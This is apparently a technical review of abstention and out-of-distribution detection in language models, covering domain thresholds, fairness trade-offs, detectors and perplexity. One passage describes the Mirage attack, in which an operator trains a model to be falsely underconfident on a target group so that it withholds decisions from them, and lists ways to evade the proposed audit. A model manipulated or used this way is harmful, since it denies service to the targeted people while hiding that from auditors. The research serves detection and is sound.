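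Better calibration helps place a threshold, but it can't make up for confidence scores that don't rank right answers above wrong ones. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. It got 72% of licensing-exam questions right, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78. On specialist questions with ten options, it got only 15% right and the AUROC was 0.506. Five corrections, including one that gave more weight to questions resembling the licensing exam, raised the AUROC to 0.507 at best. When confidence is this uninformative, moving the threshold changes how many questions the system answers but hardly changes its error rate on them. Retrieving documents for every specialist question raised accuracy to 26%, and no rule that retrieved only at low confidence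 did better.

The specialist questions also demand expert reasoning, so a lack of training text may not explain the collapse. She and colleagues repeated the test with five much larger models, using the models' stated confidence, and found AUROCs from 0.41 to 0.61 on the specialist questions. Two of the five models had AUROCs close to 0.5 even on the licensing exam, so their stated confidence was uninformative in general.

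### A separate threshold for each domain

Where confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones within a domain, the builder can group the labelled questions by domain and use each group to set that domain's threshold. The error guarantee then applies to each domain separately. It requires exchangeability only within each domain, so it still holds when the mix of domains changes, such as in a week when most users write in Maltese.

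*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard science questions. When the share of hard questions rose from a third to a half, the single threshold exceeded the 10% error budget in up to 47% of trials. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, separate thresholds stayed within the budget in every trial. The groups were based on the model's own confidence, which might have favoured separate thresholds. When another model's scores defined the groups instead, the single threshold failed in 31% and 36% of trials for the two models, and separate thresholds failed in 2%.

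Keeping a risk bound in every domain at once is harder than keeping it in one. If each of 20 domains has a 5% chance of breaking its bound, and the failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The usual correction divides the 5% chance of failure by the number of domains. For a 5% risk target, this raises the number of error-free answers needed from 59 to 117 in every domain, including the rarest. Scarce labels can sharply reduce the share of questions a model answers. With a 10% risk target and labelled questions only from a new dataset, Llama-3.1-8B could answer 70% of questions given 500 labelled ones, 28% given 50, and none given 25.

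The paper's own method arranges groups in a tree, so a domain with fewer than 30 labelled questions uses the threshold of a broader group. The system can still answer questions in that domain, but the guarantee applies only to the broader group as a whole, not to the domain separately.

The tree also reduced the share of science questions answered, from 85% with a single threshold to 48% for Qwen3-4B, and from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B. Error rates among the answers fell to about 2%, far below the permitted 10%, so much of that reduction was not needed to meet the target. On MMLU-Pro, where the groups included real academic subjects, the models were too inaccurate for a 10% target, and the system answered almost no questions.

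The system must also identify the domain of each question as it arrives. Software can usually recognise a language, but an English question about Maltese inheritance law may look like any other legal question. If the system picks the wrong domain, it applies a threshold meant for different questions. Such a threshold can perform badly, as in Moon's test of a threshold calibrated on one question set and applied to another.

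Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, set a threshold for each question without assigning it to a single domain. They train a classifier to estimate the probability that the question belongs to each domain, and weight the labelled questions from each domain by that probability. If the classifier puts a question at 70% tax law and 30% inheritance law, the threshold comes from both sets of labelled questions in those proportions. When they used this to detect hallucinations, the share caught stayed close to the target as the mix of questions changed, but varied widely with a standard threshold. Their proof that the method meets its target requires the classifier to be accurate, or at least right on average for each mix of domains, which is hardest to check where examples are scarce. If the labelled questions have no domain labels,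 the method can weight them by their similarity to the new question, but the same proof doesn't apply.

A builder can also calibrate the score within each group and apply one threshold to the resulting probabilities. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) groups questions by topic and by features of the model's reasoning. On TriviaQA, using both kinds of group reduced the average squared gap between confidence and outcome from 0.185 with topics alone to 0.170.

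Separate thresholds do not make abstention better at detecting unknown gaps. Suppose the builder of the 10,000-question system gives the rare domain its own threshold, so that the system answers only 50 of the domain's 500 questions and its risk there falls to 5%. Flag recall rises from 40% to 90%, and flag precision from 17% to 32%. But the builder had to name the domain and label its questions first, so the extra abstentions reveal only what the builder already suspected about the training data.

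### Equal risk or equal coverage

A builder who sets a separate threshold for each domain can equalise risk or coverage across domains, but usually not both. Once the builder has chosen a domain's risk, that domain's risk-coverage curve determines how many of its questions the system can answer.

The argument for equal risk is that people can rely equally on the answers they receive, whatever their language or subject. The drawback is that people get the fewest answers in the domains where the model performs worst. In Grimbly's test, holding African-language answers to the English error rate left only 7.6% of the questions answered.

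Equal coverage gives everyone the same chance of getting an answer, but some people get worse answers. To answer 90% of the rare questions in the example, the system would have to give 150 more answers, all with lower confidence than the present 300. Even if the error rate stayed at 30%, wrong answers in the rare domain would rise from 90 to 135, and overall risk would rise to 5.3%, above the target.

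Equal coverage also conflicts directly with using abstention as a flag. Sahoo and colleagues prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of the group. Abstentions would then be no more common in a sparse domain than anywhere else. They also derive a formula for the size of the conflict. Averaged over all levels of overall coverage, a group's coverage falls short of the overall figure by

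(1 − group's share of questions) × (AUROC − 0.5)

where the AUROC measures how well low confidence identifies members of the group. If low confidence identifies questions from a 5% domain with an AUROC of 0.70, coverage in that domain is on average 19 points below overall coverage. With one threshold, any improvement in the flag means less service for the people it flags.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that deferring uncertain cases to people is "far from a neutral fix", because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also finds that confidence-based abstention burdens small subgroups. But it cites Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), who showed that a classifier forced to decide every case cannot always satisfy certain fairness criteria, so abstention can also improve fairness.

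*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that applies separate confidence thresholds to decisions that look fair and decisions that look unfair. To tell them apart, the system checks whether a decision about a person fits a pattern of discrimination, and whether similar people in a favoured group fared better. If a decision looks fair, the system withholds it when confidence is low. If it looks unfair, the system withholds it when confidence is high and reverses it when confidence is low. It passes withheld decisions to a human reviewer with the reasons.

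Giving every group the same statistical guarantee need not lead to equal outcomes. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave people lists of possible answers to help them decide. Making the lists equally likely to contain the right answer for every group increased the disparity in the decisions, presumably because the harder groups needed longer lists, which are less helpful. The team recommends lists of equal size instead. (Researchers in that field call the equal guarantee "equalized coverage", which is unrelated to the share of questions answered.)

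The better choice for a question-answering system depends largely on what follows an abstention. If a Maltese-speaking clerk replies within the hour, equal risk means a short wait for the user, and the extra abstentions are reasonable protection. If the user gets nothing, a 7.6% answer rate amounts to a refusal of service, and some users might prefer a less reliable answer with a clear warning. Jones and colleagues left the drawbacks of abstention and the fairness of unequal coverage to later work.

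Chow's rule uses one threshold without trying to equalise risk or coverage across domains. If the score is calibrated within every domain and abstention carries the same penalty everywhere, the threshold treats any two answers with the same chance of error alike. Risk and coverage will still differ between domains, but only because the model's chances of being right differ. This depends on calibration, which is hardest to achieve in domains with little training data.

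### Abstention as a pretext

An operator can also abstain in bad faith. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could mark them as "uncertain" and send them to a long review, which looks more cautious than a rejection. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls this "strategic abstention".

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, built an attack of this kind, called Mirage, to show that it works. The operator picks a target group and trains the model further. Outside the group, training proceeds as usual. Inside it, training pushes the model towards a nearly even spread of probabilities that still favours the right label:

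probability of the right label = ε + (1 − ε)/C

probability of each other label = (1 − ε)/C

Here C is the number of labels and ε is a small number the operator chooses. With two labels and ε = 0.2, the right label gets 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. The model still picks the right label, but with any threshold above 0.6 it abstains on the whole group.

In a test on loan data, the attack targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the dataset. Accuracy within this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it. Overall accuracy also barely changed, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

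The auditor can instead compare confidence with accuracy. When a model really lacks data about a group, its low confidence should come with more wrong answers. After Mirage, accuracy is high despite the low confidence. The proposed audit sorts a reference set of labelled cases into bands of confidence and flags any band where average confidence and accuracy differ by more than a set tolerance. In the targeted band, the gap was 11 percentage points on the loan data and 58 points in an image test that targeted pictures of willow trees. Models are usually overconfident in sparse domains, as in the tests on basketball players and African languages, so marked underconfidence about a rare group would be a reason to investigate.

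A dishonest operator could report false confidence scores to the auditor. Rabanser and colleagues prevent this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the operator prove cryptographically that the scores came from a particular model without revealing the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model, but an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per picture for ResNet-50, an image classifier far smaller than current language models.

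The audit only works if the reference set includes enough people from the targeted group, and detection weakened as the team removed people from that group. An auditor who doesn't know which group to suspect may therefore miss a rare one. A model that fails the audit wasn't necessarily made underconfident on purpose, because ordinary training can have the same effect. The paper therefore treats failure as grounds for further investigation.

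An operator could pass this audit and still make the model abstain more often for an unwanted group. The audit checks confidence scores, not the threshold applied to them, so an operator with separate thresholds could set a stricter one for that group without altering the scores. To detect this, the auditor would also have to inspect each group's threshold and abstention rate. An operator could also leave the group's data out of training. The model would then be uncertain and inaccurate about that group, and its abstentions would reflect a real lack of data that the operator had deliberately created.

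## Adding an out-of-distribution detector

A separate threshold for each domain helps only with domains that the builder has named. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might find others, because it needs a reference set rather than a list of domains. Researchers usually set its threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

### Four common detectors

Of the four most common detectors, two use a classifier's outputs and two use its features, which are the numbers its last hidden layer computes for an input. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more familiar input.

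The maximum softmax probability is the maximum class probability from earlier sections under another name.

The energy score uses the logits f, the raw numbers that the classifier converts into probabilities:

score = ln Σ exp(f(c))

Suppose a two-class classifier gives one picture logits of 10 and 5, and another picture logits of 4 and −1. Probabilities depend only on the gap between logits, so the top class gets a probability of 0.993 for both pictures. Their energy scores are 10.0 and 4.0, a difference that can help identify the unfamiliar picture if familiar ones tend to produce larger logits.

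The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features, h, with the average features μ(c) of each class:

score = −min (h − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(c)), taken over all classes c

Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how much familiar features vary around their averages. A gap of 3 counts as 9 in a direction where familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 1, but as 1 where the standard deviation is 3. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared Mahalanobis distance with ordinary distance on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.73 for ordinary distance.

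The nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the familiar data. It measures the distance to the k-th closest reference example:

score = −‖h − h(k)‖

| Detector | Reference data needed to compute the score |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | none beyond the trained classifier |
| Energy | none beyond the trained classifier |
| Mahalanobis distance | enough examples to estimate the averages and the covariance, with labels if each class has its own average |
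| Nearest-neighbour distance | the features of all the reference examples, stored for comparison |

All four also need some familiar inputs to set the threshold. A chatbot has no fixed list of classes, so detectors for language models mostly use features. They often average the features of all the tokens in a text and compare that average with the averages of reference texts.

### A reference set for a whole pretraining corpus

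The natural reference set for a small classifier is its training data. The equivalent for a language model would be its pretraining corpus, which most developers keep secret. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) add in *AP-OOD* that developers train these models in several phases, so it isn't clear which data define "familiar", and that the data are so broad that it is hard to find anything clearly outside them.

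Even with an open corpus, a sample can easily miss the sparse domains. Hofmann and colleagues fitted their detector to 100,000 reference texts. If Fijian makes up 0.0001% of a crawl, a random sample of 100,000 pages contains no Fijian about 90% of the time. The detector would then have no more evidence about Fijian than about a language that is missing from the corpus. The builder would need to sample ten million pages to get ten Fijian pages on average.

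The builder could instead take an equal number of pages from each language. The sample would then include some Fijian, but it would no longer show which languages are rare.

### What the detectors measure

Detectors based on uncertainty measure how unsure a classifier is about which of its known labels fits an input, while detectors based on features measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training data. Li and colleagues argue that the main problem is that neither estimates the probability that the input came from a different source, and that a better reference set or scoring formula wouldn't fix this.

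Classifiers can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show several objects and so have more than one right label, which makes classifiers unsure about them. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with pictures of classes that the classifiers had never learned, uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers also gave confident labels to pictures of striped textures, which matched none of their classes. Across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar pictures, a threshold on maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

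The same happened with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, it accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from image captions, so it detected these unfamiliar pairs no better than guessing would. The caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, and BART may have judged many of them correctly, so accepting them isn't necessarily a fault in an error filter.

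Feature-based detectors fail when the classifier never learned the relevant features. One detector could barely tell dogs from aeroplanes, cats and trucks, because the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. The classifier labelled 95% of its ordinary test pictures correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

Li and colleagues estimated how much error any feature-based detector would make by building an "oracle" for four classifiers trained on ImageNet. The oracle was a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real detector can't be trained this way because it has no examples of the unfamiliar pictures it must catch. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two kinds. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. This is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear oracle might do better,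 but no detector can recover information that the features lack.

A second source of error is that most features are irrelevant to any particular comparison. The team reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combined directions, chosen using the unfamiliar pictures, and applied the Mahalanobis distance again. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformer classifiers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

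A builder can't use this improvement without knowing in advance which unfamiliar images the model will receive, because the directions that helped detect one set made detection worse on the other two. Relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant meant to discount irrelevant features using only familiar data, barely improved detection with the transformers and sometimes made it worse.

The usual remedies also had limited success:

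- Adding the Mahalanobis score to the maximum softmax probability helped on some datasets but not consistently.
- Training a classifier to be unsure about a set of foreign pictures improved detection of most new classes. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures.
- A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, given cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else", also recognised bottles and cans as something else. It failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.
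- A very large model pretrained on internet-scale data still left more than 5% irreducible error on the hardest set.

Measuring epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either, because this uncertainty shrinks as the familiar data grow. With unlimited familiar data it would vanish, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

In a comparison of 54 image models, those pretrained on the larger collection that the unfamiliar pictures came from were much better at detecting unfamiliar classes. These models could tell that a picture didn't belong to their 1,000 final classes partly because they had already learned from similar pictures. If language models behave the same way, detectors will be best at flagging subjects that pretraining covered well and worst at flagging sparse domains.

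### Strong results on text

Out-of-distribution detectors often work, particularly on text from a clearly different source. Hofmann and colleagues tested their detector, AP-OOD, on a model trained to summarise BBC news. The unfamiliar inputs were articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar articles, AP-OOD accepted 4.7% of the unfamiliar texts, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method.

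Much of AP-OOD's improvement comes from learning which tokens to weight more heavily before it compares a text with the reference set, instead of averaging them all equally. For example, suppose every text has two tokens, each with two features. Familiar texts have tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfamiliar ones have tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so no detector that uses plain averages can separate them.

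The detector is also fast, taking about 7 milliseconds for 32 texts, while writing the summaries took 35 seconds. A system can therefore reject an unfamiliar input before generating anything.

Results were weaker on translation from English to French, where the average AUROC for the same kind of test was 0.75, compared with 0.99 on summarisation. For legal texts it was 0.63.

The test most relevant to domains with little training data used Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on an open corpus called the Pile. The reference set represented the whole corpus, and the unfamiliar texts came from five other sources. The table gives the AUROC for each source. Perplexity here measures how poorly the model predicts the input.

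| Source | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Perplexity | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clinical records | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Posts on 4chan, a web forum | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Company annual reports | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

AP-OOD had the best average, 0.87. But at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar text, it accepted 88% of the 4chan posts and 91% of the annual reports. Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing on 4chan because it usually rated the posts as more typical of the Pile than the Pile's own text.

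Ganguly and colleagues report even better scores for a different task, detecting harmful prompts. Their reference set is about 40,000 safe prompts, and the detector flags prompts whose position relative to their nearest neighbours is unusual. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the offensive messages in OffensEval, the detector wrongly flagged 2% of safe prompts, compared with 75% for the best competing method. However, the safe test prompts came from the same collections as the reference set, and the offensive messages came from elsewhere. Some of the detector's success may therefore come from differences in source or style rather than harm.

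### Why a sparse domain can look typical

Hofmann and colleagues define an input as out of distribution when its probability density under the familiar data is below some threshold. A domain with little data does not necessarily have low density, because the density of each kind of text also depends on how many kinds the domain's data is spread over. If the data covers only a few kinds, their density may be above the threshold.

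| | Common domain | Rare domain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 10% | 0.1% |
| Kinds of text | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Density of each kind | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

The rare domain has a hundredth as much data as the common domain, but its text looks ten times more typical, measured by density. For example, the rare domain might be a small language whose few websites carry mostly weather forecasts and Bible translations, and the common domain might be fiction. A threshold between the two densities would flag everything in the common domain and nothing in the rare one, so flag recall and flag precision would both be zero.

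A nearest-neighbour detector would have the same problem. On average, a random reference sample of a million texts contains 0.1 texts of each kind from the common domain and one text of each kind from the rare domain. The sample would therefore include a text of the same kind for only about 10% of new texts from the common domain, compared with 63% of those from the rare domain.

The example assumes that all kinds of text within a domain are equally common and equally unlike one another. If the rare domain were as varied as the common one, with a million kinds, its density would be a hundred times lower and both detectors would rank the domains correctly. A density score therefore depends on a domain's variety as well as its size, and can't separate the two.

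Li and colleagues give a similar example with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common and a model learns the frequency of each breed, any dog looks 100 times more unusual than any cat. They propose measuring density over broader categories, here "dog" and "cat". Applied to the two domains above, this would give the correct shares of 10% and 0.1%. But the builder would have to choose the domains and measure how much data each has, which is the corpus count that the detector was supposed to replace.

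Even a perfect density model isn't necessarily the best detector. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones are from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar curve, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Using that density as the score gives an AUROC of 0.86, while treating larger numbers as less familiar gives 0.92. As Li and colleagues explain, the best detector uses the ratio of the familiar and unfamiliar densities, and a model of familiar inputs provides only one of them.

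### Defining "out of distribution" for models trained on the web

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection originally meant finding inputs of a type that was missing from the training data. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) note in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* that training on web-scale text has made it less clear which inputs those are. Recent papers mostly avoid the problem by defining OOD relative to a narrower set of data.

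| Work | What counts as familiar | What the tests vary |
|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | text with high density under the training data | the source of the text |
| Ganguly and colleagues | a collection of safe prompts | whether a prompt is harmful |
| Shaheen and Mendelson | requests within an assistant's chosen scope | the topic or purpose of a request |

Under the last two definitions, a subject can be out of distribution even if the model has read a lot about it. The football report sent to the Maltese bank is an example.

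Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, took another approach and trained a small model whose limits they knew. Its training data were simple children's stories with practically no typing errors, so any text with typos was unfamiliar. They then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many such features correspond to recognisable concepts. The score, which is higher for unfamiliar inputs, is

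score = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder's version, ĥ, reproduces the hidden state h, relative to the usual error s. In the second term, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature was active in the autoencoder's training data. The score multiplies the strength of a feature that was active one time in a thousand by 6.9, and of one that was active half the time by zero. (Despite its name, this "energy score" is unrelated to the energy score for classifiers.)

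The table gives the AUROC for separating clean stories from stories with typos.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Sparse-autoencoder score | 0.82 | 0.999 |

The second term of the formula comes closest of these methods to measuring rarity directly, but it measures how rare a feature is in the autoencoder's training data, which may differ from the model's. The autoencoder the team used for Llama 3.1 8B was trained on conversations between users and chatbots, so its rare features are those that rarely come up in chats. Scores for clean and misspelled stories also overlapped more in Llama, probably because its pretraining data already contained many typos.

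Shaheen and Mendelson also use sparse autoencoders, but look at how features change from one layer to the next. They record which features follow one another on in-scope requests, and flag requests whose transitions are unusual. In an early version, looking at pairs of neighbouring layers instead of single layers raised the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92. With the smaller of two models, the final version was much worse on CLINC150, whose requests fall into 150 narrow types. They attribute this to the features being too coarse, so that different types of request activate the same ones. An obscure subject could go unnoticed for the same reason if it activates the features of a better-known one.

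None of these four papers tested how the score changes as a domain's training data gets scarcer. Hofmann and colleagues used only sources that were supposed to be absent from the Pile. Suresh and colleagues varied the degree of unfamiliarity by changing how many words had typos, but the model had seen practically no typos of any sort. A test of scarcity would take domains with known shares of an open corpus, such as 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%, and check whether the score changes steadily with the share. Each domain would also need to contain similarly varied text, or a difference in variety could look like an effect of size.

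### Rejecting likely errors and unfamiliar inputs together

A builder may want a system to reject both familiar questions that the model would get wrong and inputs that the system was never meant to handle. The optimal rule combines the model's confidence with the detector's score, while the obvious design sets a separate threshold for each.

Suppose a wrong answer to a familiar input costs 1, answering an unfamiliar input costs b, and abstaining costs c. Let p be the chance that the answer is right if the input is familiar, and let r be the odds that the input is unfamiliar. The expected cost of answering is then

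(1 − p + b × r) / (1 + r)

The system should answer when this is no more than c, which means when

p ≥ 1 − c + (b − c) × r

If the input is certainly familiar, r is zero and this is Chow's rule. Otherwise, provided that answering an unfamiliar input costs more than abstaining, the required confidence rises with the odds that the input is unfamiliar. With c = 0.2 and b = 1:

| Odds that the input is unfamiliar (r) | Confidence required to answer |
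|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 |
| above 0.25 | never answer |

An input with a confidence of 0.85 and r = 0.1 would pass separate thresholds of 0.80 for confidence and 0.25 for r. The combined rule rejects it because the two moderate risks add up to more than the penalty for abstaining.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives an optimal rule of this kind, with a confidence threshold that depends on the input. The rule reduces to Chow's rule when accepting an unfamiliar input carries no penalty, and to a threshold on the ratio between the two densities when the task is only to detect unfamiliar inputs.

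The rule is optimal only if the builder knows the costs, if p is a true probability on familiar inputs, and if r is correct. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because

r = (density of x among unfamiliar inputs / density of x among familiar inputs) × (share of unfamiliar inputs / share of familiar inputs)

The builder therefore has to know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like and how common they will be. Suppose an input is twice as probable under the unfamiliar data as under the familiar data. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, r is 0.02 and the required confidence is about 0.82. If 20% are unfamiliar, r is 0.5 and the system should abstain on that input however confident it is.

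*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) also found, in experiments with image classifiers, that the ranking of methods changed with the share of unfamiliar inputs, their source, and the relative weight given to each kind of error. Changes that improved how well a method detected unfamiliar inputs often made it worse at the combined task. A builder who adds the detector with the best published AUROC might therefore end up with a worse system.

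*SCOD* (2024) shows that many existing methods can't be relied on to learn a nearly optimal rule, however much data they have, because they use only familiar data and make no explicit assumptions about unfamiliar data. Its method also uses an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which a deployed system collects in its logs, although the mixture may change over time.

For a sparse domain, the effect of the combined rule depends on whether the builder classifies the domain's texts as familiar. If the builder does so because the texts were in the pretraining data, r stays low and only the confidence score can trigger an abstention. In the tests on basketball players and African languages, that score fell much less than accuracy.

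If the builder counts the domain as unfamiliar, the system will abstain there more often. But estimating r requires examples from the domain, so the builder must already have identified it. The cost b should also reflect how often the model is wrong there, since it will get some questions right. If it is wrong 30% of the time, b is 0.3, and an input with r = 0.2 needs a confidence of only 0.82 instead of 0.96. If it is wrong less than 20% of the time, answering has a lower average cost than abstaining, and the optimal rule gives no reason to abstain just because the domain has little training data.

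## Why fluent generated text escapes the detectors

Most of the detectors described so far score the user's text, but a builder may also want to score the model's output. Perplexity is the obvious choice because the model has already computed the probabilities, but it is low on almost any subject because a language model writes by choosing tokens it rates as probable. Low perplexity shows that the wording is familiar, but the training data may still have covered the subject poorly.

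### A false name in a fluent sentence

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it equals 1 if the model was certain of every token. Take two sentences of ten tokens each:

| Sentence | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, with a false name | nine at 0.9, the name at 0.2 | 1.29 |
| True, but less idiomatic | ten at 0.7 | 1.43 |

A system that rejects any sentence that scores above 1.35 would show the false sentence and withhold the true one. The two would score the same only if the probability of the false name fell to 0.07, or to 0.006 if both sentences had twenty tokens. A longer name makes little difference, because the later tokens of a name are nearly certain once the model has written the first.

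A model trained on almost no text about a minor Maltese bishop has still been trained on thousands of biographies, and it can take its sentence patterns from them. Only the names, dates and places are specific to the bishop, and the model can fill in even those with common ones, as when the models Ni and colleagues tested gave obscure basketball players well-known birthplaces.

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, found that, at matched length, 74–98% of the output of commercial models from 2025 was more predictable (had lower perplexity) than the median text by a professional human writer.

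*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found no correlation between perplexity and factual accuracy in generated texts on scientific topics. Some of the models were fine-tuned with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example. Their texts often had lower perplexity than those from the model without differential privacy, but were less accurate on average.

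### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar data

Likelihood can also mislead when the model didn't generate the input. An old proposal was to train a generative model, which estimates how probable an input is, and to refuse any input with a low estimate. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this can fail when a model is trained on one collection of pictures and shown another. The table gives the average number of bits per pixel value, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

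| Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training pictures, which averaged 3.39 bits. The whole distribution was shifted, so a few outliers did not cause this, and the same thing happened with three different kinds of model. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave animals and vehicles a lower likelihood than house numbers. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the same failure.

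Researchers proposed several explanations. For one class of models, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap to the two datasets' means and variances and the curvature of the model's density. Roughly, pictures that cluster near the centre of the training data can get a higher density than the training data themselves, which are more spread out. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most common when the unfamiliar data are simpler. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019), Kamoi and Kobayashi instead attributed the failure to the common assumption that a model's hidden variables follow a single bell curve. Replacing the single curve with a mixture of curves lowered the likelihood of unfamiliar pictures in two pairs of datasets.

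Another explanation is that the most probable inputs are not the typical ones. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads. Yet all heads comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because so many sequences have roughly 90 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) therefore tests whether the likelihood of the inputs is typical of familiar data, so it also flags inputs whose likelihood is too high. This test caught the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases. It probably wouldn't catch a fluent falsehood, because its perplexity is normal for generated text.

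Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the problem in bacterial DNA. The likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which says little about which bacterium it came from. They treat an input as a mixture of background and meaningful content, which in text would be common function words and the words that carry the subject. To remove the background, they train a second model on copies of the training data with some letters changed at random, usually 10–20% of them. The score is

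log-likelihood ratio = log p(x | main model) − log p(x | background model)

Suppose the two models rate two short texts as follows, with the function words' probability first and the subject words' second.

| Text | Main model | Background model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject, unusual phrasing | 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻¹⁸ | 10,000 |
| Unfamiliar subject, common phrasing | 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻¹³ | 1 |

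The main model alone assigns the unfamiliar text ten times the probability of the familiar text. Taking the ratio cancels the effect of the function words, and the familiar text then scores far higher. On the DNA data, the ratio raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar bacteria from 0.626 to 0.755.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out that the ratio cancels the background only if both models capture it equally well. The ratio also needs a familiar dataset that differs from the general background. For a model pretrained on the whole web, there is no obvious broader background to use for comparison.

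### Likelihood as a measure of style

Likelihood depends strongly on style, as the errors of AI-text detectors show. Many detectors treat predictable text as machine-made, so they misclassify polished, formal human writing. Smirnov measured this by comparing formal with informal human writing. In the table, an AUROC above 0.5 means the score rates formal writing as more machine-like.

| Score | AUROC, formal against informal human writing |
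|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.675 |
| Rank of each token among the model's predictions | 0.907 |
| How often the token was the model's top prediction | 0.870 |
| Binoculars (normalised) | 0.454 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (normalised) | 0.328 |

The last two tools adjust a text's likelihood for what is typical of similar text, and they have a slight or clear bias in the opposite direction. Smirnov's explanation is similar to the DNA study's. The best test for machine authorship would divide the text's probability under AI writing by its probability under human writing. Perplexity approximates the first probability and leaves out the second.

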